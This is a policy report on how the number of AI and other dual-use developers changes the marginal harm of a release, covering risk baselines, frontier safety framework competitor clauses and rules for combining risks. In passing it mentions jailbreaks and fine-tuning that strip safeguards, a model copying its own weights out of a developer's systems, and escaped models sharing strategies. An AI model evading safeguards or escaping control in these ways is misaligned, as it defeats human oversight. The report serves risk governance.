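# How the number of developers affects the marginal harm of releasing dual-use technologies

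## What it means for another developer to add harm

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. Laboratory work on a dangerous virus can lead to a vaccine or an outbreak. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to break in. In this report, a "developer" is anyone who produces the technology, whether or not they share it. Often several developers can make much the same technology, so the harm that one of them adds depends on what the others have done. This matters most when a developer decides whether to publish the technology, delay its release, or let only some people use it.

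Suppose that two developers, A and B, have each written an equally good program that breaks into hospital computer networks. Hospitals want such a program to test their defences, and extortionists want it too. A published its program last year, and B is deciding whether to publish. How much harm B would add depends mostly on how the harm comes about. For some harms, B would add nothing, because anyone who wanted such a program already has A's, while for others B could add as much harm as A's program does alone.

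Misuse is harm that somebody intends. An extortionist needs only one working program, so B's release may add almost nothing to misuse if a similar tool is already out. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says this requires that misusers know about the existing tool, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both tools together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely.

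An accident is harm from a technology that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Accidents grow with the number of people exposed. If B's chatbot is as careless as A's and brings in as many new users as A already has, the doubling answer is about right. (If B only takes users away from A, total exposure stays where it was.)

Loss of control is a harm specific to AI. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In an illustration by Williams and colleagues, one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, and a second could double that chance. The 1% figure is made up, and the doubling assumes that the two risks are roughly independent. They may not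 be if both developers use the same flawed methods.

Both answers appear in discussions of virus research. Williams and colleagues note that where several laboratories already handle a virus, people may judge the added risk of one more to be fairly low. However, *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that if your laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning of another just as careless does not make your conduct acceptable. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because one more laboratory holding the virus is of little help to a terrorist looking for a sample but, if it is careless, adds another place from which the virus can leak.

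Even within misuse, the added harm varies from case to case. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) compared freely downloadable AI models with the tools people already had. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because older image editors took skill, whereas a model adapted to one person's likeness made the work easy for anyone. Their judgment about software flaws concerns the models of early 2024 and does not apply to the hacking-capable models of 2026.

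### Building, restricted access and open release

A "second producer" may have built the technology and kept it, offered restricted access to it, or released it openly, and these acts give outsiders very different powers. Under restricted access, people use the technology through a service, or only chosen users can use it, and the developer can monitor and withdraw that access. An open release publishes the technology so that anyone can copy and keep it.

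For AI, the differences arise from a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data for a particular purpose. In a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch.

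Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Some are built into the weights, as when a developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are outside the model, including input and output filters, staff who monitor for abuse, and security on the computers that store the weights. Fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals, and the filters and monitoring work only while the model runs on machines that the developer or a cooperating host controls. A developer that releases the weights therefore gives up most of its safeguards.

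A developer who builds a model without releasing it gives outsiders nothing to use, but the model can still do harm through an accident or a loss of control on the developer's own premises, or through theft. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen weights would pose much the same dangers as published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft. A developer who regrets building a model can delete it, but any rivals who have learned that such a model is possible will still know it can be done.

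Restricted access lets outsiders use the model on the developer's terms, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which allows their own software to send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The developer can close an account, withdraw a feature or fix a fault for every user at once. But users share "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards, and NTIA says that fine-tuning through an API can weaken the safeguards too. Closing an account also doesn't retrieve malicious code that its owner has already obtained.

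Open release means publishing a model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and share the altered version without the developer seeing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such models as coming with "no undo button". Websites that host models can take a file down, which deters casual misusers, but copies still circulate elsewhere. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Licence terms forbid some uses but are hard to enforce. Accidents are also harder to correct, because a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

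Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models published with their training data and code. The important division for harm is between the levels at which the developer still runs the model and those at which anyone can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its boundary at the point where developers lose operational control. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse this afterwards.

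However, not everyone can make equal use of a model with open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that running and adapting the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the misuse risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has an interest in the matter. The barrier is nonetheless real, though it gets lower as computing gets cheaper.

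The harm a second developer adds depends more on which of these acts each developer performs than on the number of developers. If A has published its weights and B offers an equally capable model through a monitored service, a criminal has little reason to use B's. If A instead runs the monitored service and bans abusers while B publishes its weights, B's release supplies most of the opportunity for misuse. Özcan and colleagues describe this second situation in AI, where one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

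For loss of control, the number of developers may matter more than the number of releases, since a system can escape control before anyone outside has used it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from openness because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but it doesn't address whether another developer makes it worse.

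### Marginal and absolute harm

The marginal harm of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Absolute harm is the total expected harm, whoever contributed to it. Expected harm weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of 500 break-ins counts as 50. The usual term for expected harm in the literature is "risk".

Suppose hospitals would suffer 10 successful break-ins a year if neither A's program nor B's existed. They suffer 50 now that A's is public, and would suffer 52 if B published too. The marginal harm of B's release would be 2 break-ins a year, and the absolute harm after it would be 52. A's release had a marginal harm of 40 when A made it. The programs are equally good, so the difference comes entirely from the order of release, and if B had published first, its release would have added 40 break-ins a year and A's would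 have added 2.

B's decision should depend on the 2 break-ins its release would add. If B holds back, the hospitals still suffer 50, and B cannot bring that number down to 10 by withholding its own program. Counting all 52 against B would therefore overstate the benefit of holding back. The benefits of a release should be counted the same way, and NTIA defines marginal benefits alongside marginal risks. A hospital that already tests its networks with A's program gains little from B's. Anyone who discounts the harm of a release because "it is already out there" has to discount its benefits for the same reason.

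The total, 50 or 52, is the figure to use when judging whether the hospitals are safe. A health ministry needs it to decide how much to spend on repairs, and a government needs it when considering rules for A, B and everyone else. NTIA, which uses marginal analysis throughout, warns that the method does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

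A comment under *marginal risk is bs* shows that a developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very high. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first to succeed will have failed to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that no sane person would accept. Williams and colleagues give an example from law in which the marginal harm is zero. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No mine could have saved him by taking precautions alone, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

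Small additions also add up. If twenty-five more developers each added 2 break-ins, the hospitals would go from 52 to 102, even though no single release looked serious. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of total risk before they compare releases at the margin. That seems right, and it means the release decision still depends partly on the absolute figure, because B's 2 break-ins matter more if they push the total past what the hospitals can cope with.

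Marginal harm should be expressed as a number of break-ins, deaths or dollars, not as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Few numerical estimates of marginal risk exist. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because researchers can compare two models, whereas catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. But Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still says it is unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones.

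### The order of the steps

The hospital figures were given. To estimate them for a real technology, an analyst has to settle six things in order, because the later estimates depend on the earlier ones.

1. Choose the baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the release. Against a world with A's program in it, B adds 2 break-ins; against a world with neither program, the same release appears to add 42.
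2. Decide how harms combine. Some are additive, growing by the same amount with each equal release, as leaks do with each careless laboratory, while others level off after the first.
3. Check for substitutes, meaning existing products that a would-be misuser could use instead, to the same effect. A's program is a substitute for B's only if extortionists can find it and get it to work.
4. Estimate timing. If another developer is certain to publish a program just like B's in six months, B's release brings the extra harm forward by half a year, and the cost is about 1 break-in in total instead of 2 every year.
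5. Allow for other developers, who may react. B's release could prompt A to drop a precaution, and B's restraint could make it easier for others to hold back.
6. Choose between open release, delay and restricted access, by weighing the marginal harm of each against its marginal benefit. A developer who delays or restricts access can still publish next year, so doubt about any of the earlier estimates counts most heavily against the open release.

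## Choosing what a release is compared with

Two analysts can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about how much harm it adds, because they are comparing it with different things. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, found that developers don't consistently specify which comparison they are making. The review separates "pre-AI" baselines, which are worlds without modern AI systems (for instance, with only the technology of 2023), from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. These two categories contain at least five baselines, which are used to answer different questions.

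### Five possible baselines

A comparison with no AI shows how much the technology itself contributes to a harm. Suppose A's and B's hospital programs are AI models. By this test, each adds 40 break-ins a year, the number it would add if it were the only one. The two scores can't be added together, because both programs together bring the total only to 52. Either program is therefore dangerous in an extortionist's hands, which matters when deciding how closely to guard it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, the capability levels that signal serious misuse risk are relative to a world without generative AI.

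*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates such a baseline by breaking an attack into parts and quantifying each part as it would go without a language model. The numbers come from historical rates, past cases and incident reports, and a specialist in the field reviews every scenario. The paper then estimates what the language model changes. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so all of the risk counts as added.

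A fixed past date is similar but easier to pin down, because there are records. Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assesses a model, before counting any safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Comparing with a past date measures how much worse things have become since then, but it doesn't separate the causes. If the hospitals had 6 break-ins in 2023 and would have 10 today without either program, because they have since put more machines online, then 4 of the extra break-ins have nothing to do with AI.

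The developer's own previous model is the natural comparison for deciding whether a new version needs fresh testing. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one. But a developer who compares each version only with the one before it may never see a change big enough to act on. Google avoids part of this problem by measuring change from the last version that went through a full assessment, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new one.

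A release is compared with a rival's model to find out whether a misuser could get the same help elsewhere. When A's program is already public, releasing B's adds 2 break-ins. This comparison is useful for little besides misuse, and it holds there only if misusers can and would switch to the rival's product.

A release can also be compared with the world expected without it, which includes what rivals have already released, what they would release anyway, and what defenders would do in the meantime. This baseline can make a release look either less or more harmful than a comparison with today's world does, though people often assume it favors the developer. The release looks less harmful if somebody else is about to publish the same thing. But suppose the hospitals are repairing the flaws that A's program finds, and break-ins would fall to 40 next year without B's release. If B's program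 finds some flaws that A's misses, publishing it might raise the figure to 45. B's release would then add 5 break-ins, more than the 2 that a comparison with today's world suggests.

This last baseline is the right one for B's decision because only it isolates what B can change. It is also the hardest to estimate, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company counts the systems it expects from its competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The paper leaves open whether a company's own existing models belong in the baseline. The answer seems to depend on how the company released them. A company can't take back weights it has already published, so those belong in the baseline. But it can still withdraw a model it runs as a service, and counting that model in the baseline would let the company use one risky product to excuse another.

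Williams and colleagues also list a comparison with human performance on particular tasks. This comparison measures what a model can do. To assess harm, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would use the model for the purpose in question and how far they would get without it.

### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework

Marginal-risk analysis of open AI models largely began with Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They applied their six-step framework to two kinds of misuse.

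The analyst starts by naming one threat, the people behind it and their resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malicious code need separate analyses. Kapoor and colleagues, who complain that researchers often lump such threats together, chose the automated search for software flaws. The next two steps describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. In this case, the risk came from free tools that attackers already had, and the defences included layered security and cash rewards for people who report flaws.

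The analyst waits until the fourth step to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. At the fifth step, the analyst considers how easily defenders could deal with any new risk, for instance by using the models too. Finally, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best search tools, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

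The assessment was worse for faked sexual images, mainly at the fourth and fifth steps. The existing risk was substantial, as one bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models also made it easy to target particular people, and because many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, it was no longer feasible to keep them out of circulation. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the versions adapted for this purpose and the images themselves.

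Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing emails to biological weapons. Six were incomplete, usually because they left out some of the steps. Researchers who seemed to disagree about how dangerous open models were had often analysed different parts of the problem. For example, one might show that an open model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, while another points out that the same information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't establish an increase in risk on its own. Tse and colleagues reported in 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

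The framework also allows baselines other than the present state of the world. An analyst can compare a model's open release with a restricted release of the same model, which is often the choice a developer faces. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version would be safe, because users get around the safeguards on APIs too.

Tse and colleagues compare open models with the best closed ones. They want the most intensive testing, with outside audits and monitoring after release, for an open model that exceeds the closed ones, and standardised tests for one that equals them. Matching a closed model is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because the open model lacks the monitoring that closed models have.

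Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, or to count what society loses if a developer holds back. They add that it covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who completes all six steps therefore has an estimate of marginal harm but still needs another method for deciding whether to release.

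### Companies that use a rival's model as the baseline

Most large AI companies now publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they apply when they find them. Thirteen organisations had done so by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

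Some companies' frameworks take other developers' models into account more than others. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft measures the help a new model gives against existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's framework from the same month mentions existing tools and published research, which might include other models. These provisions affect how dangerous a company judges its model to be. A competitor clause goes further by letting a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had such clauses in 2025, and Google has a similar provision.

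Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track" to pass one soon, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could therefore invoke the clause before the rival's model existed. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. According to the Forum's summary, Anthropic would also keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's. The clause was still in version 2.2, of May 2025.

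OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025, with more conditions. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. The clause applies even if the rival has developed such a model but not released it, which is odd if the reasoning is that misusers can already get the capabilities elsewhere. Both companies revise their policies regularly, so the current texts may differ from these spring 2025 versions.

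Google's first framework, in May 2024, didn't mention competitors' models. The second, in February 2025, made adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision for lowering security if other public models were just as capable and less secure. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Google considers rivals' models when it judges whether the remaining misuse risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are publicly available with few safeguards.

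Google's list of factors for judging a deployment leaves out rivals' models when the risk comes from misaligned models (those with aims that their developers didn't intend) or from models that speed up AI research. It makes sense to treat these risks differently from misuse, because a criminal can switch to a rival's model, whereas a rival's misaligned model doesn't make Google's any safer. Google doesn't make the same distinction for security. Even for models that speed up AI research, Google may accept its protection of model weights as adequate if that protection matches what others give to similar models. A human thief may well go to the least secure company, but Google also counts on security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, and a competitor's weak security doesn't reduce that danger.

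Under its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if A's and B's models would each be enough for an attack, neither uniquely enables it, so neither reaches Meta's critical threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

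Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document, mostly drops this test. A model now reaches the "high" threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which can be true of two equally capable models at once. The old wording remains in part of the "critical" threshold, for deployments whose risk Meta can't mitigate. Meta has also changed the baseline it uses to define the "net new" outcomes its framework covers. In 2025, by the Forum's account, these were outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other advanced AI models. The newer definition compares outcomes with what people could do using everything except general-purpose AI. Meta has thus moved from a post-AI baseline towards a pre-AI one, and no longer disregards a dangerous capability because a competitor's model has it too.

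### What a company would have to verify

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given reasons for their clauses. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from lowering its own would be small. OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unguarded model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk. Williams and colleagues suspect a further motive that none of the frameworks mentions. Safeguards cost time and money, and a company that keeps them while others don't may fall behind. (They also point out that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, so the commercial case is less one-sided than it looks.)

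To rely on a competitor clause, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can reliably establish any of them. The first is that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A company may have to judge a rival's model from published test results alone, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own.

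The rival's safeguards must also be weaker, which is hard for another company to judge. Developers keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others aren't visible in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably couldn't judge a rival's.

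Finally, weakening the safeguards must not meaningfully raise total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, which safeguards to relax and by how much. Whether relaxing them raises risk meaningfully depends on the type of harm and on whether the rival's model is a real substitute.

All three have to hold. If a company were 80% sure of each, and its errors were independent, it would be only about 51% sure of the whole argument. Assuming independence is probably too generous, because the likely mistakes all favour the company. It has an interest in overrating the rival's capabilities and underrating its safeguards, and both errors justify cutting the company's own costs. None of the frameworks explains how the company would carry out these checks.

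A rival's model is much easier to assess when its weights are public, because anyone can then test it directly, with or without its trained refusals. A competitor clause that applied only to open models would therefore be easier to defend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to partly take this approach. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to make comparisons with open models when deciding how well to protect its weights, but find it less clear whether the company may do so for other safeguards.

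A company also takes a legal risk if it drops a safeguard because a competitor has none. Having once adopted the safeguard, it can hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Small increases that add up

Even if every company does all of this correctly, releases that each add only a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose total risk starts at 100 and each release raises it by 5%. The total is 105 after one release, 110.25 after two, and about 163 (100 × 1.05¹⁰) after ten. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would have approved all ten, although together they raised risk by about 63%. The fifteenth release would push the total past double its starting level.

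Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Each company measures from the level that the previous one left, so the earlier increases aren't counted. This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake or acts in bad faith. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies this dynamic as the main danger of post-AI baselines. One careless release also raises the baseline for everybody else, which gives reckless developers an outsized influence.

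The post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. This criticism is fair when the baseline includes other developers' dangerous systems, but much weaker when the baseline is a world with no AI. Comparing a release with no AI still measures marginal risk, but a competitor's recklessness doesn't make the release look less harmful.

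One remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed baseline. Suppose a rule caps total risk at 20% above its original level of 100. The first three releases go ahead and bring the total to about 116. The fourth would bring it to nearly 122, so its developer has to add safeguards or hold back the release. If every developer follows the rule, the total never exceeds 120.

If one developer doesn't follow the rule, a fixed baseline can block other releases that would add little risk. Suppose a careless developer raises the total from 100 to 160 in one release, and a careful developer has a product that would add 1. Under the 20% rule, the careful developer may not release, which leaves the total at 160 instead of 161. Users lose the product's benefits, the developer loses business, and total risk is far above the limit either way. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this objection,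 arguing that a static standard could handicap developers when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may not be able to keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. The Forum has an interest in this argument because its members would be the ones handicapped, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. The example does assume that the estimate of 1 is right, and the verification problems above suggest that companies will often underestimate the risk they add.

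European transport regulation has a rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB (roughly "globally at least as good"), that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system, for example, has to be at least as safe as the good ones already in use. Like a competitor clause, GAMAB compares a new system with existing ones, but it sets the bar at the state of the art rather than at the least careful competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

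Even so, the transport rule would not by itself stop risk from accumulating in AI. A new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so total risk doesn't rise if the new system is no more dangerous. But a new AI model is often used alongside existing ones, and ten models that are each as safe as the safest existing one can still do more harm together than one.

A company can use more than one baseline. For misuse, Google defines its danger levels against a world without generative AI and considers rivals' models only when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly used a fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment and a competitor clause for the safeguards. This prevents a model from no longer counting as dangerous just because similar ones exist. It doesn't limit total harm, however, because every company could still reach the danger level and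 cite the others' models to justify relaxing its safeguards.

Somebody therefore has to keep a running total of risk since a fixed date, alongside the marginal estimates that developers use for their own decisions. No single company can do this well, since it would need to know about everyone else's models and safeguards. Williams and colleagues see creeping risk as especially plausible when no regulator or other body tracks the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers disclose which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which for open models would mean preparing before release.

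## Working out how harms from several developers combine

Anyone who keeps a running total of risk needs a rule for combining the harms from successive releases. Adding them up works for some harms but is badly wrong for others. Four rules cover most cases, and they give very different estimates of how much the nth developer, the latest to arrive, adds to the existing harm.

### Four rules

Under the sum rule, total harm is h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, where hᵢ is the harm from the ith developer's product. The nth developer therefore adds hₙ. This rule fits harm to a product's own users, which grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose A's chatbot has a million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 10,000 of them each year, so it harms 100 people a year. B's chatbot has 500,000 users and gives such advice at the same rate. If none of B's users used a chatbot before, B's release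 harms an additional 50 people a year.

If 200,000 of B's users came from A, the number of people exposed rises only to 1.3 million, and B adds 30 cases a year. B can even reduce the total harm if its chatbot harms only one user in 50,000 each year. A's remaining 800,000 users then suffer 80 cases a year and B's 500,000 suffer 10, for a total of 90 instead of the 100 that A would cause alone. The sum rule still works, but the analyst has to recount A's users after B arrives. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which arise from the way AI models reshape institutions and incentives, might also grow with each deployment.

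Under the maximum rule, total harm equals the harm from the most dangerous version available, max(h₁, …, hₙ). The nth developer adds max(0, hₙ − the previous highest), which is zero unless its product is more harmful than every earlier one. This fits misuse by experts, as long as they can and do switch to the best tool. Suppose developer A's hacking program would cause 40 extra break-ins a year on its own, and developer B's better one would cause 55. Once A's is out, B's adds 15. A third program that would cause 30 on its own then adds nothing. Released in the opposite order, the three would have added 30, 25 and 0, for the same total of 55.

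Some disasters can happen only once, or do so much damage that a second would hardly matter. An AI system that permanently escapes human control is one example. If developer i has a chance pᵢ of causing the disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). The symbol Π means that the brackets for all the developers are multiplied together. Each bracket is the chance that one developer avoids disaster, so the product is the chance that they all do. The nth developer adds pₙ × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ₋₁), which is its own chance of disaster times the chance that nobody before it has caused one. Multiplying the total by the damage gives the expected harm. (The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several developers makes a mistaken release.)

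The interaction rule applies to harms that arise between holders of a technology, such as a war between two states that both have a new weapon. A group of n holders contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the nth holder adds n − 1 of them. If each pair causes the same harm k, the nth holder adds k(n − 1). For example, if each pair clashes once in a thousand years on average, two holders produce one clash in that time and ten holders produce 45, nine of which involve the tenth holder.

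The assumption that every pair is equally dangerous is crude. Allies are unlikely to fight, and a second holder may deter the first from attacking anybody, in which case k is negative for that pair. For AI, we have very little basis for choosing a value of k. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, but give no figures. The rule is useful for its count of pairs, which shows how quickly such a harm could grow if most pairs are dangerous.

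### Where the rules come from

Economists have worked out some of this for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to provide them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to the traditional assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets the minimum of the individual contributions. For example, a sea wall around an island protects it only as well as the wall's lowest stretch does. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the maximum, as when several teams look for a cure and every patient receives the best one.

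The sum rule applies to harms unchanged. Best-shot becomes the maximum rule, with attackers in place of patients. Weakest-link also becomes the maximum rule, because the developer with the lowest protection poses the greatest danger. Suppose three companies run equally dangerous models, and their safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts at misuse. A persistent misuser will end up at the third company, so overall protection is only as good as that company's safeguards. If the first company improves from 99% to 99.9%, nothing changes.

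Real cases often lie between the rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two alternatives as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases between them and the simple sum. The hospital break-ins are a better-shot case, because B's program added 2 a year, compared with 0 under the maximum rule and 40 under the sum rule. An analyst who expects a case like this can estimate the harm a second product adds as a share of the harm it would do alone, which here is 5%.

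Hirshleifer's distinction also affects how willing people are to do their part. In Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, theory suggested that free riding (leaving the work to others) would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot, and the experiments strongly confirmed this. When a harm follows the maximum rule, holding back is a weakest-link good, because a single release undoes everyone's restraint. That is mildly encouraging as long as every developer is holding back, though a developer who would profit from releasing has an extra motive to do so.

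The chance of at least one disaster always lies between the values given by two of Hirshleifer's three rules, though it doesn't match any of the three exactly. It is at least as high as the largest single pᵢ and no higher than the sum of them all. Which of these bounds it is closer to depends on how large the risks are and whether they share causes.

### Why small risks add up almost fully

The table shows the chance of at least one disaster when every developer carries the same independent risk, and how much of that chance the last developer adds.

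| Number of developers | Total chance at 1% each | Added by the last | Total chance at 30% each | Added by the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 51% | 21 points |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 points | 83.2% | 7.2 points |
| 10 | 9.56% | 0.91 points | 97.2% | 1.2 points |

If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding the chances gives 2% for two developers and 10% for ten, which is almost right. The totals are slightly too high because addition counts cases where several developers cause a disaster more than once. For two developers, the chance of that overlap is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. At 30% each, it is 9%, which is far too large to ignore. With nine developers at 30% each, there is already a 96% chance that at least one causes a disaster, so a tenth adds little to the risk.

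Adding up the developers' individual risks gives a good estimate only when the total is small, even if each developer's risk is small. If a hundred developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and the hundredth developer adds only 0.37 percentage points.

The same arithmetic determines how much the total risk falls when developers drop out. If ten developers each pose a 1% risk and one drops out, the total falls by nearly one percentage point. The next to drop out reduces it by about the same amount, so a developer can usefully drop out without waiting for the others. If each of the ten poses a 30% risk, one dropping out lowers the total only from 97.2% to 96%. Nine would have to drop out to bring it down to 30%, and most of the reduction would come from the last few. When individual risks are high, developers therefore have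 much more to gain from an agreement than from acting alone.

The at-least-one rule is easy to overuse. If a disaster can happen again and does the same damage each time, the right measure is the expected number of disasters, which is the sum of the individual chances. If ten factories each have a 30% chance of an explosion that kills 100 people, the expected total is three explosions and 300 deaths. The tenth factory adds 30 expected deaths, as many as the first, so the 1.2 points in the table greatly understate its harm.

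### What shared causes of failure change

The figures in the table assume that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. This is often false. For instance, ten companies that adapt the same open model may all inherit the same hidden flaw.

If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and all their failures would have the same cause, they fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1%, and the last nine developers add no risk. If their failures never coincide, the chance rises to 10%. If their failures are independent, it is 9.56%, which is close to the top of this range, so assuming independence is cautious when the risks are small.

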